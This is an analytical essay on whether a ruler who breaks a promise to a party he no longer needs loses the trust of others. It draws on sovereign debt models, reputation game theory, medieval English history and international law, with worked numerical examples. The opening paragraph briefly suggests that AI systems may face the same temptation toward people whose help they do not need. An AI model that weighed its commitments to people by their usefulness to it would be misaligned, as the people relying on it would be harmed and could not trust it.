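# Whether Breaking a Promise to One Party Costs a Ruler the Trust of Others

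## Why a ruler might keep a promise to someone no longer needed

A merchant can go to court if another merchant breaks a contract, but a sovereign's creditor, ally or subject usually cannot, because the sovereign controls the force on which a court would rely. Economists and political scientists call this the commitment problem. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010), a study of medieval England, states that a ruler powerful enough to keep order is also powerful enough to take his subjects' property, so they have little reason to believe his promises not to. States face the same problem, and AI systems may too when they have made promises to people whose help they do not need.

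The problem also harms rulers. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the economic historian Avner Greif quotes Edward I of England, who observed in 1283 that many foreign merchants were staying away from his kingdom because their property was not safe there. A ruler therefore wants the recipients of his promises to believe him, most of all before they have lent the money or fought the battle. Afterwards the promise is only a burden, and he may be tempted to openly refuse to honour it.

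Writing the promise into a constitution does not guarantee that the ruler will keep it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that a constitution restrains a sovereign only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have an incentive to abide by it after making the bargain. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, considers it still unclear when powerful leaders will obey limits that other self-interested people have to enforce.

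In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) argued that each party to such an agreement stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of continuing. No outsider decides whether a violation occurred or was an accident, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the relationship. Telser's 1987 chapter of the same name opens with a passage from Machiavelli's *The Prince*. In that passage, from the chapter *Concerning the Way in Which Princes Should Keep Faith*, Machiavelli advised a wise lord not to keep his word when doing so would hurt him and "when the reasons that caused him to pledge it exist no longer". He thought experience supported this advice, writing at the start of the chapter that the princes of his time who had done great things had taken little account of their promises.

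### Repeated dealing

The usual reply to Machiavelli is that rulers need to borrow, trade and fight more than once. A king who keeps a lender's money this year will not get a loan from that lender next year. North and Weingast call this restraint the "long arm of the future", and in many simple models it is enough to make the king repay him.

A ruler's incentive to keep such a promise is stronger the more the ruler cares about the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, the present value of one unit received next period. It is below 1 partly because people are impatient and partly because the relationship, or the ruler, may not last that long. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit due next period is worth 0.9 today, and a unit due the period after is worth 0.81. One unit every period forever, starting next period, is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 today. A relationship that yields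 10 a period is therefore worth 90 today, but with a discount factor of 0.5 it is worth only 10.

North and Weingast thought war was the main reason rulers stop caring about the future. A king who may lose his throne this summer has little use for a good credit record next year, and they pointed to a long history of reneging during major wars. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, was less sure that war and impatience go together. Some rulers attack because money has become easier to raise, and they may discount the future less than before. Barzel could not determine which effect dominated in medieval England. North and Weingast's argument seems safest for rulers who are fighting to survive.

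Under bilateral reputation, the simplest form of repeated dealing, only the cheated party withdraws cooperation. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, uses this idea to define an "absolute" leader as one whose supporters deal with him separately and cannot observe or respond to his treatment of one another.

### Why bilateral reputation fails

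Bilateral reputation protects a party only as far as the ruler values that party's future cooperation. If the cooperation is worth little or nothing to the ruler, the threat to withdraw it gives the ruler little or no reason to keep a promise.

A ruler can stop needing someone because another party offers the same service. According to North and Weingast, medieval states generally honoured their debts, but a series of major repudiations came after a second and usually larger source of funds appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a crusading order that had become a major lender. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, cites a rough estimate that Jewish wealth in England came to no more than £6,000 in 1274, while Italian merchants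 bought more than £23,000 of wool there in a typical year late in the century.

Barzel argues that English kings protected Jewish lenders as long as taxing their business brought in more than seizing their assets would. Henry III began imposing confiscatory taxes in about 1239, around the time untaxed Italian lenders were becoming prominent. Barzel admits that the evidence is "rather spotty", and Koyama doubts that the Italians directly replaced the Jewish lenders, since the Italians lent only to a tiny elite. In Koyama's account, Henry's taxes had ruined the Jewish lenders by the 1250s, and a wool tax agreed with Parliament in 1275 gave the Crown a better income. The two accounts differ on the cause, but in both the Jewish lenders had little left to offer the king when Edward expelled them in 1290.

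Greif's chapter describes a less obvious case, in which a city needs its visiting merchants as a group but can do without any one of them. In its model the city taxes the merchants and pays to protect them. Total trade grows with the number of merchants until it reaches a peak, where one merchant more or less makes no difference. If the city stops protecting a few merchants at that point, it immediately saves the cost of their protection. Those merchants never return, but the city loses almost no tax revenue because total trade hardly changes. Cheating them is therefore profitable at any discount factor, since even the most patient ruler has almost no future loss to weigh against the saving.

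### A ruler with ten counterparts

Suppose a ruler has ten counterparts and a discount factor of 0.9. He still needs nine of them, each of whom yields him 10 a period. He would lose 90 if one of the nine stopped dealing with him from the next period on, and 810 if all nine did. The tenth, say an old creditor with nothing left to lend, will yield nothing more, and the ruler can gain 100 now by refusing to repay him. If only the tenth retaliates, the ruler loses nothing and keeps the 100.

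Only the other nine can give the ruler a reason to keep his promise to the tenth. The breach would not harm these onlookers, but the ruler still needs their cooperation. If they leave or demand better terms because of the breach, he suffers a reputation spillover. He keeps the promise only if the spillover would destroy at least 100 of the 810, or about 12.3%. If one onlooker left for good, the ruler would lose 90, which is not quite enough. Two leaving would be enough, as would all nine staying on terms an eighth worse for him.

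If the tenth counterpart still yielded 10 a period, its departure would cost the ruler 90. Losses from the onlookers would then have to make up only the remaining 10, about 1.2% of 810. In this example, the required spillover is ten times as large when the counterpart is dispensable.

The threshold also moves quickly with the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of one needed counterpart | Value of all nine | Share the breach must destroy |
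|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 190 | 1,710 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 810 | 12.3% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 360 | 27.8% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 135 | 74.1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | more than everything |

Below a discount factor of about 0.53, the ruler would cheat the tenth even if all nine onlookers left him for good.

The tenth is not always safest when any breach loses the ruler everybody's cooperation. Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, modelled a firm that makes informal promises to many workers. If each worker reacts only to his own treatment, the firm keeps a promise only when the relationship with that worker is worth more than the gain from cheating him. If all of them react to any breach, the firm compares the total gain from cheating with the total value of its relationships, so profitable relationships can support promises that would fail alone. But a firm that will lose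 everyone for one breach may as well break every promise at once. Suppose our ruler could gain 85 by cheating each of the nine. Under bilateral reputation they are safe, because he would lose 90 for each one he cheated. If every breach loses all ten counterparts, he can cheat everyone for 865 (85 from each of the nine and 100 from the tenth) and give up only 810. Tying the tenth's promise to the others would then lead him to break nine promises he would otherwise have kept.

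### Four questions about the onlookers

Whether the ruler pays the tenth depends on whether onlookers would learn of the breach, think it is relevant to them, and act on it, and on whether the ruler still needs them.

Suppose each of the nine has a 50% chance of hearing about the breach, a 50% chance of thinking it relevant if they hear of it, and a 50% chance of leaving if they think it relevant. Multiplying these gives each a 12.5% chance of leaving. The ruler's expected loss is then 101.25, which is just enough to make him pay. If any one of the three chances drops to 40%, the expected loss falls to 81 and he cheats.

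Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) pointed out in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that news of a breach can make honesty profitable even among traders who seldom meet, though in a large community it would be impossibly costly for everyone to keep track of everyone else. The effect also depends on who hears the news. In a second version of Greif's model, word of each abuse reaches several times as many merchants as the city cheated, and all of them stay away. The city still gains by cheating, because the cheated group is so small that losing several times as many merchants makes a negligible difference.

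People who know the details of a breach may still think it has nothing to do with them. Levin describes how Microsoft in the 1980s and 1990s employed thousands of long-serving temporary workers, gave them orange badges instead of the blue ones regular staff had, and excluded them from the company picnic and social clubs. The head of a firm that supplied some of these workers said that people who know a job is temporary do not feel betrayed when it ends. By contrast, IBM and Hewlett-Packard had been known for decades for offering job security to their whole workforce, and both faced widespread discontent when they began layoffs.

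How onlookers will react, if at all, is harder to predict than the example suggests. In 1290 Edward I needed money from Parliament, whose members disliked the trade in debts owed to Jewish lenders. Koyama reports that Edward already had a reputation for going back on his word, so a promise to ban the lending would not have satisfied them while the lenders remained in England. He expelled the Jews, and Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346. Because the members distrusted the king, they asked him to harm a dispensable group as proof of good faith towards themselves, and they paid him for it. Onlookers' distrust can therefore add to a ruler's temptation to break a promise to someone he no longer needs.

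A ruler may also stop needing the onlookers. North, in an essay on institutions, wrote that cooperation is hard to sustain when the game is nearing its end, when players know little about each other, and when there are many of them. In the example, a ruler who came to need only one of his nine onlookers would gain 100 by breaking the promise and lose at most 90, so he would come out ahead even if that onlooker were certain to leave.

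### Trustworthiness and resolve

Much of the research on reputation in international politics concerns resolve, the willingness to fight and to bear the costs of fighting, rather than the keeping of promises. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a column from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, defines reputation as a shared perception of an actor's character, based on past actions and tied to a specific quality such as resolve. For example, an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, recounts that Saddam Hussein took the American departure from Lebanon after the deaths of marines in 1983 as a sign of weakness. The withdrawal of peacekeepers from Somalia and American caution over Kosovo strengthened his belief that the United States would not accept heavy casualties to remove him. He was judging whether Americans would carry out a threat,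 not whether they repaid their debts or honoured their treaties.

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books on the subject, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler complained that scholars had concentrated on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation. Findings about resolve do not automatically apply to trust. A king who robs his bankers to pay for a war may look more willing to fight but less safe to lend to. Resolve and trustworthiness are hardest to separate in alliances, since a state that abandons an ally under attack may be faithless, afraid, or both.

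There are three main views of when onlookers respond to a ruler's broken promise. The first is that a breach reveals the ruler's character to everyone. Economists formalise this by giving each ruler a hidden type, reliable or opportunist, which others infer from the ruler's conduct. The second is that onlookers learn only about cases like their own, so a default might alarm other bondholders but not military allies. The third is that even onlookers who know what happened will do nothing unless someone organises them, as guilds organised foreign merchants in medieval Europe.

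## The view that a breach reveals the ruler's character to everyone

A ruler has a general reputation if breaking a promise to one party makes all the others trust him less. When he repudiates a loan, his allies, merchants and subjects conclude that he is the kind of man who breaks promises, even if they never lent him money. Economists worked out much of this argument while trying to explain why governments repay foreign loans.

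### Repaying in order to borrow again

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, started with how the cheated party responds. Creditors who refuse to lend again hurt a country whose income fluctuates. Such a country borrows after a crop failure and repays after a good harvest, because it expects to want another loan when crops fail again.

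Lenders can work out from this how much is safe to lend. The gain from defaulting grows with the size of the debt, while the loss depends on how badly the country will need credit later. The credit ceiling is the debt at which the gain equals the loss. The ceiling is about 30 for a country whose income alternates between 80 and 120, if it pays no interest, has a discount factor of 0.9, and values extra spending less the more it already spends (logarithmic utility). If its income alternated between 60 and 140, it would suffer more without loans, so lenders could safely let it owe about 70.

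The threat of losing access to credit does not deter a country that will not need to borrow again. Eaton and Gersovitz pointed out that such a country will take loans while more money is coming in than going out, and repudiate them once that reverses. Lenders who foresee this will never lend to it. A fast-growing country may also have a weak incentive to repay, because it expects to be too rich to need another loan.

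### A country that can save abroad

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that the problem is much wider, because a country that can save abroad does not need its lenders even if its income keeps fluctuating.

Suppose a country borrows 100 in every bad year and repays 110 in the good year that follows. When the first repayment falls due, it defaults and keeps the 110. It deposits 90.91 of this in a foreign bank at 10% interest, which gives it 100 to spend in the next bad year, the same amount the lenders would have provided. The other 19.09 is profit. It can repeat this in every later good year, so it has as much to spend in bad years as a borrower that repays, and 19.09 more in good years. At 10% interest, these gains have a present value of 110, equal to the debt it refused to pay. Lenders who foresee this will not make the first loan.

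Actual incomes are less regular, so Bulow and Rogoff's general argument assumes that the country can buy contracts abroad that pay out more in bad times, provided it pays for them in advance. The country waits until its debt is as high as it will ever be, then stops paying its creditors and spends the money on these contracts instead. With these savings, it no longer needs its creditors. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that, under fairly general conditions, loans to small countries must rest on direct sanctions, not on a reputation for repayment.

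One reply is that a defaulter's savings may not be safe. Eaton and Gersovitz had already noted that banks impounded Iranian balances in 1979 to offset Iran's debts, and that a defaulter might have to keep its savings in gold, which earns no interest. The country in the example would still gain by defaulting, since storing 100 in gold leaves it 10 better off than repaying 110. Gold works less well when bad years come unpredictably, because one crop failure may use up the savings just before another.

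Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, showed that a government's reputation can support a large amount of borrowing if bankers can default on what they owe governments, because the government then gets lasting benefits from a good relationship with them. If bankers must honour their contracts, the benefits are only transient and reputation supports no borrowing. The defaulting government in Bulow and Rogoff's argument therefore depends on bankers honouring their contracts with it after it defaults.

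### Distrust that spreads to other relationships

Another answer is that the country can save safely but may still suffer losses outside the loan market. In *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1998) called the earlier reputation models "partial" because conduct in one arena affected reputation only in that arena. In their own model, partners who see a government as untrustworthy in one relationship also see it as untrustworthy in others, and this general reputation can support large debts.

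The benefits of the other relationship have to last. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, argued that a country has a "myriad of trust relationships", and that a default may spill over to one that has enduring benefits. Suppose the country in the example also has a mining agreement with foreign investors, worth 11 a year to it forever, and that the investors would leave after a default. At 10% interest the agreement is worth 110, just enough to make the country repay. If the mine will run out in ten years, the agreement is worth only about 68 and the country defaults.

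This is the most direct argument that onlookers can protect a party the ruler can do without. The lenders have no leverage of their own over the country, and it repays them because the miners would leave if it defaulted. But the argument holds only if the miners react to a default on somebody else's loan. In *Sovereign Debt*, a review of the research, Aguiar and Amador (2013) still listed as an important question whether default affects private investors' beliefs about property rights more generally.

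### Hidden types

The usual explanation of why a mining company should care whether a ruler breaks a promise to bondholders comes from two 1982 papers about price wars. Both addressed a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store has branches in many towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market would, but it might deter competitors in other towns.

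Selten showed that if all the players were rational and fully informed, the store would never start a price war to deter later competitors. In the last town, there are no later competitors to deter, so the store shares the market, and the last competitor, knowing this, enters. A price war in the second-last town therefore cannot change what happens in the last, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, wrote that "a plausible mechanism that connects behavior in otherwise independent markets" was missing.

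A chain store can deter competitors if they are unsure whether it enjoys price wars. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it does, and each would gain 0.5 by entering unopposed and lose 0.5 in a price war. If there are a hundred towns with one competitor in each, the first 97 competitors stay out. Even a store that hates price wars would fight an early entrant, because giving way once would convince all the later ones that it is weak. The pretence stops being worth its cost only in the last few towns.

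Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached similar results in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They defined a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about his unknown characteristics and use to predict what he will do. If others have no doubt about those characteristics, they wrote, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior". They also found that a reputation is worth more when its owner will have more chances to use it and discounts the future less.

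The store's reputation is for toughness, but the same reasoning works for honesty if the hidden trait is reliability. But both papers assume much of what the general view requires. Kreps and Wilson's store either dislikes price wars in every town or enjoys them in every town, so its conduct in one town is necessarily evidence about the rest. The behavioural rules in Milgrom and Roberts's paper repeat past conduct when similar circumstances arise. Neither paper shows that a mining agreement and a bond are similar circumstances. If a government can be scrupulous about mining agreements and careless about bonds, a default need not alarm the miners.

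### What onlookers infer from a default

Suppose that onlookers think a ruler is reliable with probability 0.6. Reliable rulers default 5% of the time, because even they sometimes run out of money, and opportunists default 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a ruler who has just defaulted is reliable:

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 0.13

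Out of 100 such rulers, 23 default, and only 3 of those are reliable, so one default lowers the onlookers' trust from 60% to about 13%. A repayment raises it only to 74%, because half of the opportunists also repay.

The result depends heavily on how often reliable rulers default:

| Chance that a reliable ruler defaults | Trust after a default | Trust after a repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 75% |
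| 1% | 3% | 75% |
| 5% | 13% | 74% |
| 20% | 38% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |

The top rows might describe a default in a prosperous year, and the lower rows a default after a ruinous war. Both kinds occur. Aguiar and Amador cite Tomz and Wright's count of 169 default episodes. Output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend at the start of an episode, but more than a third of the episodes began with income at or above trend.

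A promise to someone a ruler no longer needs is an especially good test of character. Reliable and opportunistic rulers both have reason to repay a lender they still need. If each does so 95% of the time, a repayment leaves trust at 60%. An opportunist has no such reason to repay someone he no longer needs. If he cheats such people 90% of the time and reliable rulers still do so only 5% of the time, a breach lowers trust to about 8% and a kept promise raises it to about 93%. On the general view, onlookers should therefore watch most closely how a ruler treats people who can do nothing for him. An opportunist who understands this may start keeping such promises for show. Each kept promise is then weaker evidence of reliability, but the people he no longer needs still get paid.

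Onlookers who trust a ruler less do not always withdraw. An onlooker who gains 1 from dealing with a reliable ruler and loses 1 to an opportunist would deal at 60% trust and refuse at 13%. One who stands to gain 10 for every 1 at risk would keep dealing until trust fell below about 9%. A lender could ask for a larger repayment instead of withdrawing. To get back 100 on average, a lender who recovers nothing in a default would have to ask for about 130 before the first default and about 179 after it. Eaton and Gersovitz warned that a higher interest rate alone is a poor deterrent, since a borrower who means to default again will not pay the interest either.

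### Excuses and partial breaches

The Bayes example assumes that an opportunist defaults at a fixed rate, but a clever opportunist would choose breaches that a reliable ruler might also have had to commit. Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *The Fiscal Alibi*, modelled a government whose citizens see how much tax it collects but not how much it needs. An honest government collects exactly what its expenses require. An opportunist has no expenses and keeps whatever it takes. It can collect an amount that an honest government might have needed, or seize everything and reveal that it is an opportunist.

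The opportunist never imitates small levies, because they raise too little even if they convince everyone that it is honest. It imitates large ones, so citizens trust a government less the more it collects. In equilibrium, every levy the opportunist uses gives it the same total of revenue plus the discounted value of the remaining trust. In the simplest version, with a discount factor of 0.9, collecting an extra 9% of full output must lower citizens' trust by ten percentage points. If trust fell by less, the opportunist would always choose the larger levy.

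Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, applied the same reasoning to debt. In their model, a reliable government never repudiates its whole debt, but bad luck sometimes forces it to pay only part. A government that repudiates everything therefore sees its reputation fall to zero at once. After a partial default, trust depends on how often reliable governments default by that amount compared with opportunistic ones. Larger losses for bondholders must damage a government's reputation more, or an opportunistic government would never choose a smaller default.

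Excuses weaken the restraint on a ruler. Lukyanov and Ly found that an opportunist's lifetime gains never fall when legitimate expenses become more variable around the same average. The gains rise if the large expenses that an opportunist would want to imitate become more likely. A king who is often at war therefore has a better excuse for breaking a promise than one at peace.

Better information about a government does not always help citizens at first. When Lukyanov and Ly added audits that expose an opportunist after it has collected a tax, the opportunist had less to gain from pretending to be honest. If it had sometimes pretended and sometimes seized everything, it now seized everything more often. Even before counting the cost of the audits, citizens were no better off in the first period and often worse off. They benefited later because they knew better which governments to work for.

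### Cheating everyone at once

The temptation to seize everything is a more general problem for this view. If all onlookers will desert a ruler after one breach, the ruler, like Levin's firm, may as well break every promise.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed the same problem for firms that compete in several markets and tacitly agree to keep prices high. Their agreement has to satisfy a single constraint pooled across the markets, so surplus enforcement power in one market can make up for a shortage in another.

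The ruler with ten counterparts faces the same constraint. He can gain 100 by cheating the tenth, whom he no longer needs, and each of the other nine is worth 90 to him. If he could also gain 60 by cheating each of the nine, each of those relationships would have a surplus of 30, and the total of 270 would more than cover the 100. Cheating all ten would gain him 640 and lose him 810, so he would keep every promise. If he could gain 80 from each of the nine, the total surplus would be only 90, and he would break every promise, as he did when he could gain 85 from each. The break-even point is just under 79.

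The surplus also has to protect every party the ruler no longer needs. When he could gain 60 by cheating each party he still needs, the surplus of 270 would protect two old creditors owed 100 each, but not three. A ruler who stops needing more and more of his allies and lenders over a long reign might keep his promises to the first few, then find it profitable to cheat everybody after one more.

How serious this is depends on whether he can cheat them all before they react. A king whose bankers, merchants and nobles all keep their silver in his treasury can take it in one night. But if he has promised to help an ally who is attacked, he may have nothing to gain by breaking that promise before an attack. If the nine could leave before he cheated them, he would gain only the tenth's 100 and still lose 810, so the pooled constraint would hardly matter.

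Rulers also do not behave as the strictest form of this view predicts. If one breach lost a ruler everyone's cooperation, he would cheat either nobody or everybody. Edward I expelled his Jewish lenders and went on dealing with Parliament, which paid him for the expulsion. Either Parliament already distrusted him and learned nothing new, or it did not treat his conduct towards the lenders as a guide to how he would treat its own members.

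### Regaining trust

The loss of 810 in the example assumes that the onlookers never come back. They might return, because under Bayes' rule each later repayment raises trust. In the earlier example, a default left trust at 13%. Reliable rulers repay 95% of the time and opportunists 50%, so each repayment multiplies the odds that the ruler is reliable by 1.9. Four repayments in a row bring trust back above 60%.

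If a breach proves that the ruler is an opportunist, the probability that he is trustworthy falls to zero, and no number of repayments can raise it again under Bayes' rule. In Kreps and Wilson's model, when a store gives way once, every later competitor concludes that it is weak. This assumption may be reasonable for one king, but states change their rulers and ministers. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, therefore let a government's hidden type switch back and forth without lenders seeing the change.

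In their models, trust begins to recover immediately after a full default. Lenders know that a reliable government may have taken over without their noticing, and each period without a default makes this more likely. If a reliable ruler has a 5% chance of replacing an opportunist each period, and the reverse never happens, four repayments in a row raise trust from zero to 60%. In Amador and Phelan's equilibrium, trust reaches its maximum after a finite time without default, because any opportunist would have defaulted by then.

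A ruler loses less from a breach if trust later recovers. If all nine onlookers stayed away for four periods, he would lose about 279. That would still deter him from cheating only the tenth party for a gain of 100, and even a two-period absence would be enough. If he could gain 640 by cheating all ten, all ten would have to stay away for at least fifteen periods to deter him, so four would not be enough.

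Lenders do return to countries that have defaulted. Aguiar and Amador report that most countries able to raise money abroad have defaulted at least once, and that those that default rarely do so only once. A country can default again only if somebody has lent to it since the last time. England has not defaulted since the sixteenth century or France since the eighteenth, but such lasting "graduation" is extremely rare. Repeated default could reflect a lasting national character, as the theory of types suggests, or lasting poverty.

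## The view that others learn only about cases like their own

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, pointed out that states are far from equally reliable in all their dealings, as they would be if a lasting national character explained why they break promises. At the time, the United States had paid its bills to NATO, the Western military alliance, but was behind on its dues to the United Nations. Officials at both organizations knew both payment records, but each group planned around the US record with its own organization.

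Downs and Jones concluded that all but the newest states have several partial reputations, each confined to one kind of agreement. They compared this with hiring a local teenager to build a website, which he does badly. An employer who hardly knows him may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop a plan to let him look after the house over the winter, but one who has relied on him for years will decide that he is bad at programming and still let him look after the house.

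### Which breaches should worry which onlookers

In Downs and Jones's account, the burden of keeping a promise rises and falls, and a state breaks the promise when the burden outweighs what the relationship is worth to it. An onlooker therefore has reason to revise its estimate of the state only if its own agreement with that state is subject to the same or similar changes in burden, and the state values that agreement no more than the one it broke.

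A trade dispute illustrates the first condition. The United States and its European allies were arguing over banana sales while they fought together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia. American complaints about European protectionism had little effect on the allies' ability to fight the war. The pressures that lead a government to restrict banana imports do not make it more expensive to send aircraft.

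Downs and Jones illustrated the second condition with a few Haitian security men who turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission. An American policymaker reportedly lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones argued that no one had to reassure Germany that the United States would still defend it, because no German official would have thought the United States valued the two commitments equally. They inferred this from their model and cited no German official.

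The second condition follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that the burden of keeping a promise is the same for all of a ruler's promises in any one year, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He breaks a promise when the burden exceeds the value of the relationship. If one relationship is worth 60 to him and another 90, he cheats the lesser partner in 40% of years and the greater partner in 10%. Whenever he cheats the greater partner, he also cheats the lesser one, but he cheats the greater partner in only 25% of the years when he cheats the lesser. That is still more than 10%, so Downs and Jones's rule is a little too strict. The greater partner can ignore the breach completely only if it can see that the burden this year was, say, 70.

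A dispensable counterpart is the extreme case. The ruler breaks his promise to it whenever keeping the promise is any burden at all, which is every year. After each breach, the greater partner still faces a 10% risk. If Downs and Jones are right, a breach against someone the ruler does not need should alarm only others he does not need, who have nothing to withdraw.

Downs and Jones found it "disconcerting" that reputation most protects those who need it least. They limited this point to agreements such as alliances and trade deals, in which a state can cheat one partner but not another. A state that breaks a treaty on air pollution harms every member, weak or strong, so what matters is how much it values the treaty as a whole.

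New states and new regimes are an exception. Onlookers have no separate records of how they keep different kinds of agreements, so they may take any breach as a sign of general unreliability. Partners often test a newcomer with a minor agreement before they risk a major one, which gives the newcomer a reason to keep even minor promises. Downs and Jones thought the effect on the whole international system was modest, because few states are new at any time and they soon build up separate records. The effect lasts longest in defensive alliances, because a state seldom has occasion to show whether it will defend an ally.

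### Governments that change and leaders who leave

Onlookers may also hold a breach against only the government that committed it. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, asked how easily the United States could recover from the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators thought had violated the Geneva Conventions. If foreign governments blamed that administration's views, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, no president could do much about it in the short term. Brewster noted that a reputation of this last kind has little influence on a leader, because good behavior cannot improve it much.

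Leaders also discount the future more heavily than their states would, since a president facing an election or a dictator facing a revolt may care only about the next year or two. The ruler with ten counterparts had 810 to lose because he expected the nine useful relationships to last forever. If he expects to lose power after two more periods and does not care what happens afterwards, he has only 153.9 to lose. A breach would then have to destroy 65% of that value to deter him from taking 100 from the tenth counterpart, compared with 12.3% when he had 810 to lose. With one period left, he has only 81 to lose, which is less than the 100 he would take, so he cheats the tenth whatever the others do.

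Phelan (2009), in *State Reputation as a Public Good*, reached a similar conclusion by asking who inside a state benefits from its good reputation. He expects that states generally will not keep burdensome promises to protect their reputations unless particular people can secure the benefits for themselves or domestic politics provides a reliable way to share the burden.

This part of the argument weakens the general view less than it seems to. A king who rules for life and hopes to leave the throne to his son has a much longer time horizon than a president. If onlookers judge governments rather than states, a government that breaks one promise may still lose the trust of everyone it deals with for as long as it holds power.

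### Present interests instead of past conduct

Some political scientists doubt that onlookers use past conduct much. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Appel (2013), in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, quotes Mercer's later statement that leaders in those crises, and in others around the Korean War, worried about their reputations but were often mistaken. For example, when North Korea attacked the South in 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake.

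In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. The leaders believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. They did not consider whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. Press argues more generally that leaders in a crisis look at the present stakes and balance of forces.

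If the same were true of promises, a banker deciding whether to lend to a king would consider what the king stood to gain by repaying him and ignore whom the king had cheated last year. Breaking a promise to someone the king could do without would then not damage his reputation with others. But Mercer and Press were mainly studying resolve. Hitler could count Britain's aircraft when judging whether it would fight, but a banker cannot measure a king's intentions that way and may have to infer them from what the king has done before. Opinion on resolve has also shifted since then. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* describes the books it reviews as an important step towards consensus on the importance of reputation.

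### How reliable rulers treat people they do not need

The difference between the general and the partial view comes down to one number in the Bayes example. There, reliable rulers defaulted 5% of the time and opportunists 50%, and a default cut onlookers' trust from 60% to about 13%. Now suppose that the promise was to a dispensable party, and that even reliable rulers break such promises 45% of the time:

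(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.47 ≈ 0.57

Out of 100 such rulers, 47 break the promise, and 27 of those are reliable, so breaking it lowers trust only from 60% to about 57%. The onlooker with as much to gain as to lose, who refused to deal when trust was 13%, would now keep dealing with the ruler. The lender would need to ask for only about 132 after a default, instead of about 179. Keeping the promise also has little effect, raising trust only to 62%.

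"Reliable" has a narrower meaning here than before. It describes a ruler who keeps his word to partners he needs, and those partners may not care whether he keeps it to anyone else. The dispute is therefore about how often rulers who are reliable in this sense also keep their word to partners they don't need. If most of them keep their word because they gave it, they will keep it to useless partners too, and a breach is alarming. But if most are people who can see which relationships benefit them, they will readily drop a useless partner, and a useful one learns almost nothing when they do.

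Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, made the related point that a breach everyone expects gives other states no reason to trust the country less. If a civil war makes part of a country too dangerous for environmental inspectors, the country will break its environmental treaties, but other states learn nothing new about it. In a kingdom where every king has robbed foreigners or religious minorities, others may likewise learn nothing new from one more robbery.

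But a breach leaves others' trust nearly unchanged only if reliable rulers cheat dispensable parties almost as often as opportunists do. If opportunists cheat such parties 90% of the time and reliable rulers 45%, a breach lowers trust to about 43%, which is a serious loss. Reliable rulers would have to cheat them 81% of the time for trust to stay at 57%. So the partial view is well supported only where almost any ruler would have done the same.

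### Separate reputations with links between them

Guzman accepted that a state may have several reputations but argued that reputation still matters. Suppose the United States cares a great deal about future trade agreements and little about environmental ones. If only its conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each broken trade promise does more damage than it would if onlookers averaged it with everything else the country did. Separate reputations therefore restrain a state more in the areas it cares about and less in others. This is a reason not to dismiss reputation altogether, but it does not help a dispensable party, whose promise falls in an area the ruler has stopped caring about.

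A link between the areas would help, and Guzman thought it implausible that there was none. Brewster reports that in a later book, *How International Law Works*, Guzman compared a breach to a stone dropped in a lake, with ripples that weaken as they spread. He thought onlookers would probably conclude that a state that broke one agreement was somewhat more likely to break many others. Brewster objected that they might conclude the opposite. If voters elect a Green Party, the new government may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation, and other countries may then trust it more to keep its environmental treaties.

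Her objection works for breaches that reflect a policy. It is weaker for a king who keeps his creditor's money simply because he wants it, since he probably wants other people's money too.

Onlookers may also link unlike cases because they lack the time to tell them apart. Downs and Jones admitted that their model requires a lot of information: states must follow each other's conduct in many agreements, and judge how similar the costs are and how much each agreement is worth. An official who can't do all this may simply judge a state unreliable. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can affect what others expect of him in an international crisis, depending on how similar the costs are and how salient the domestic issue is. They study conduct in crises, but the same two factors might determine how far news of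 a default spreads.

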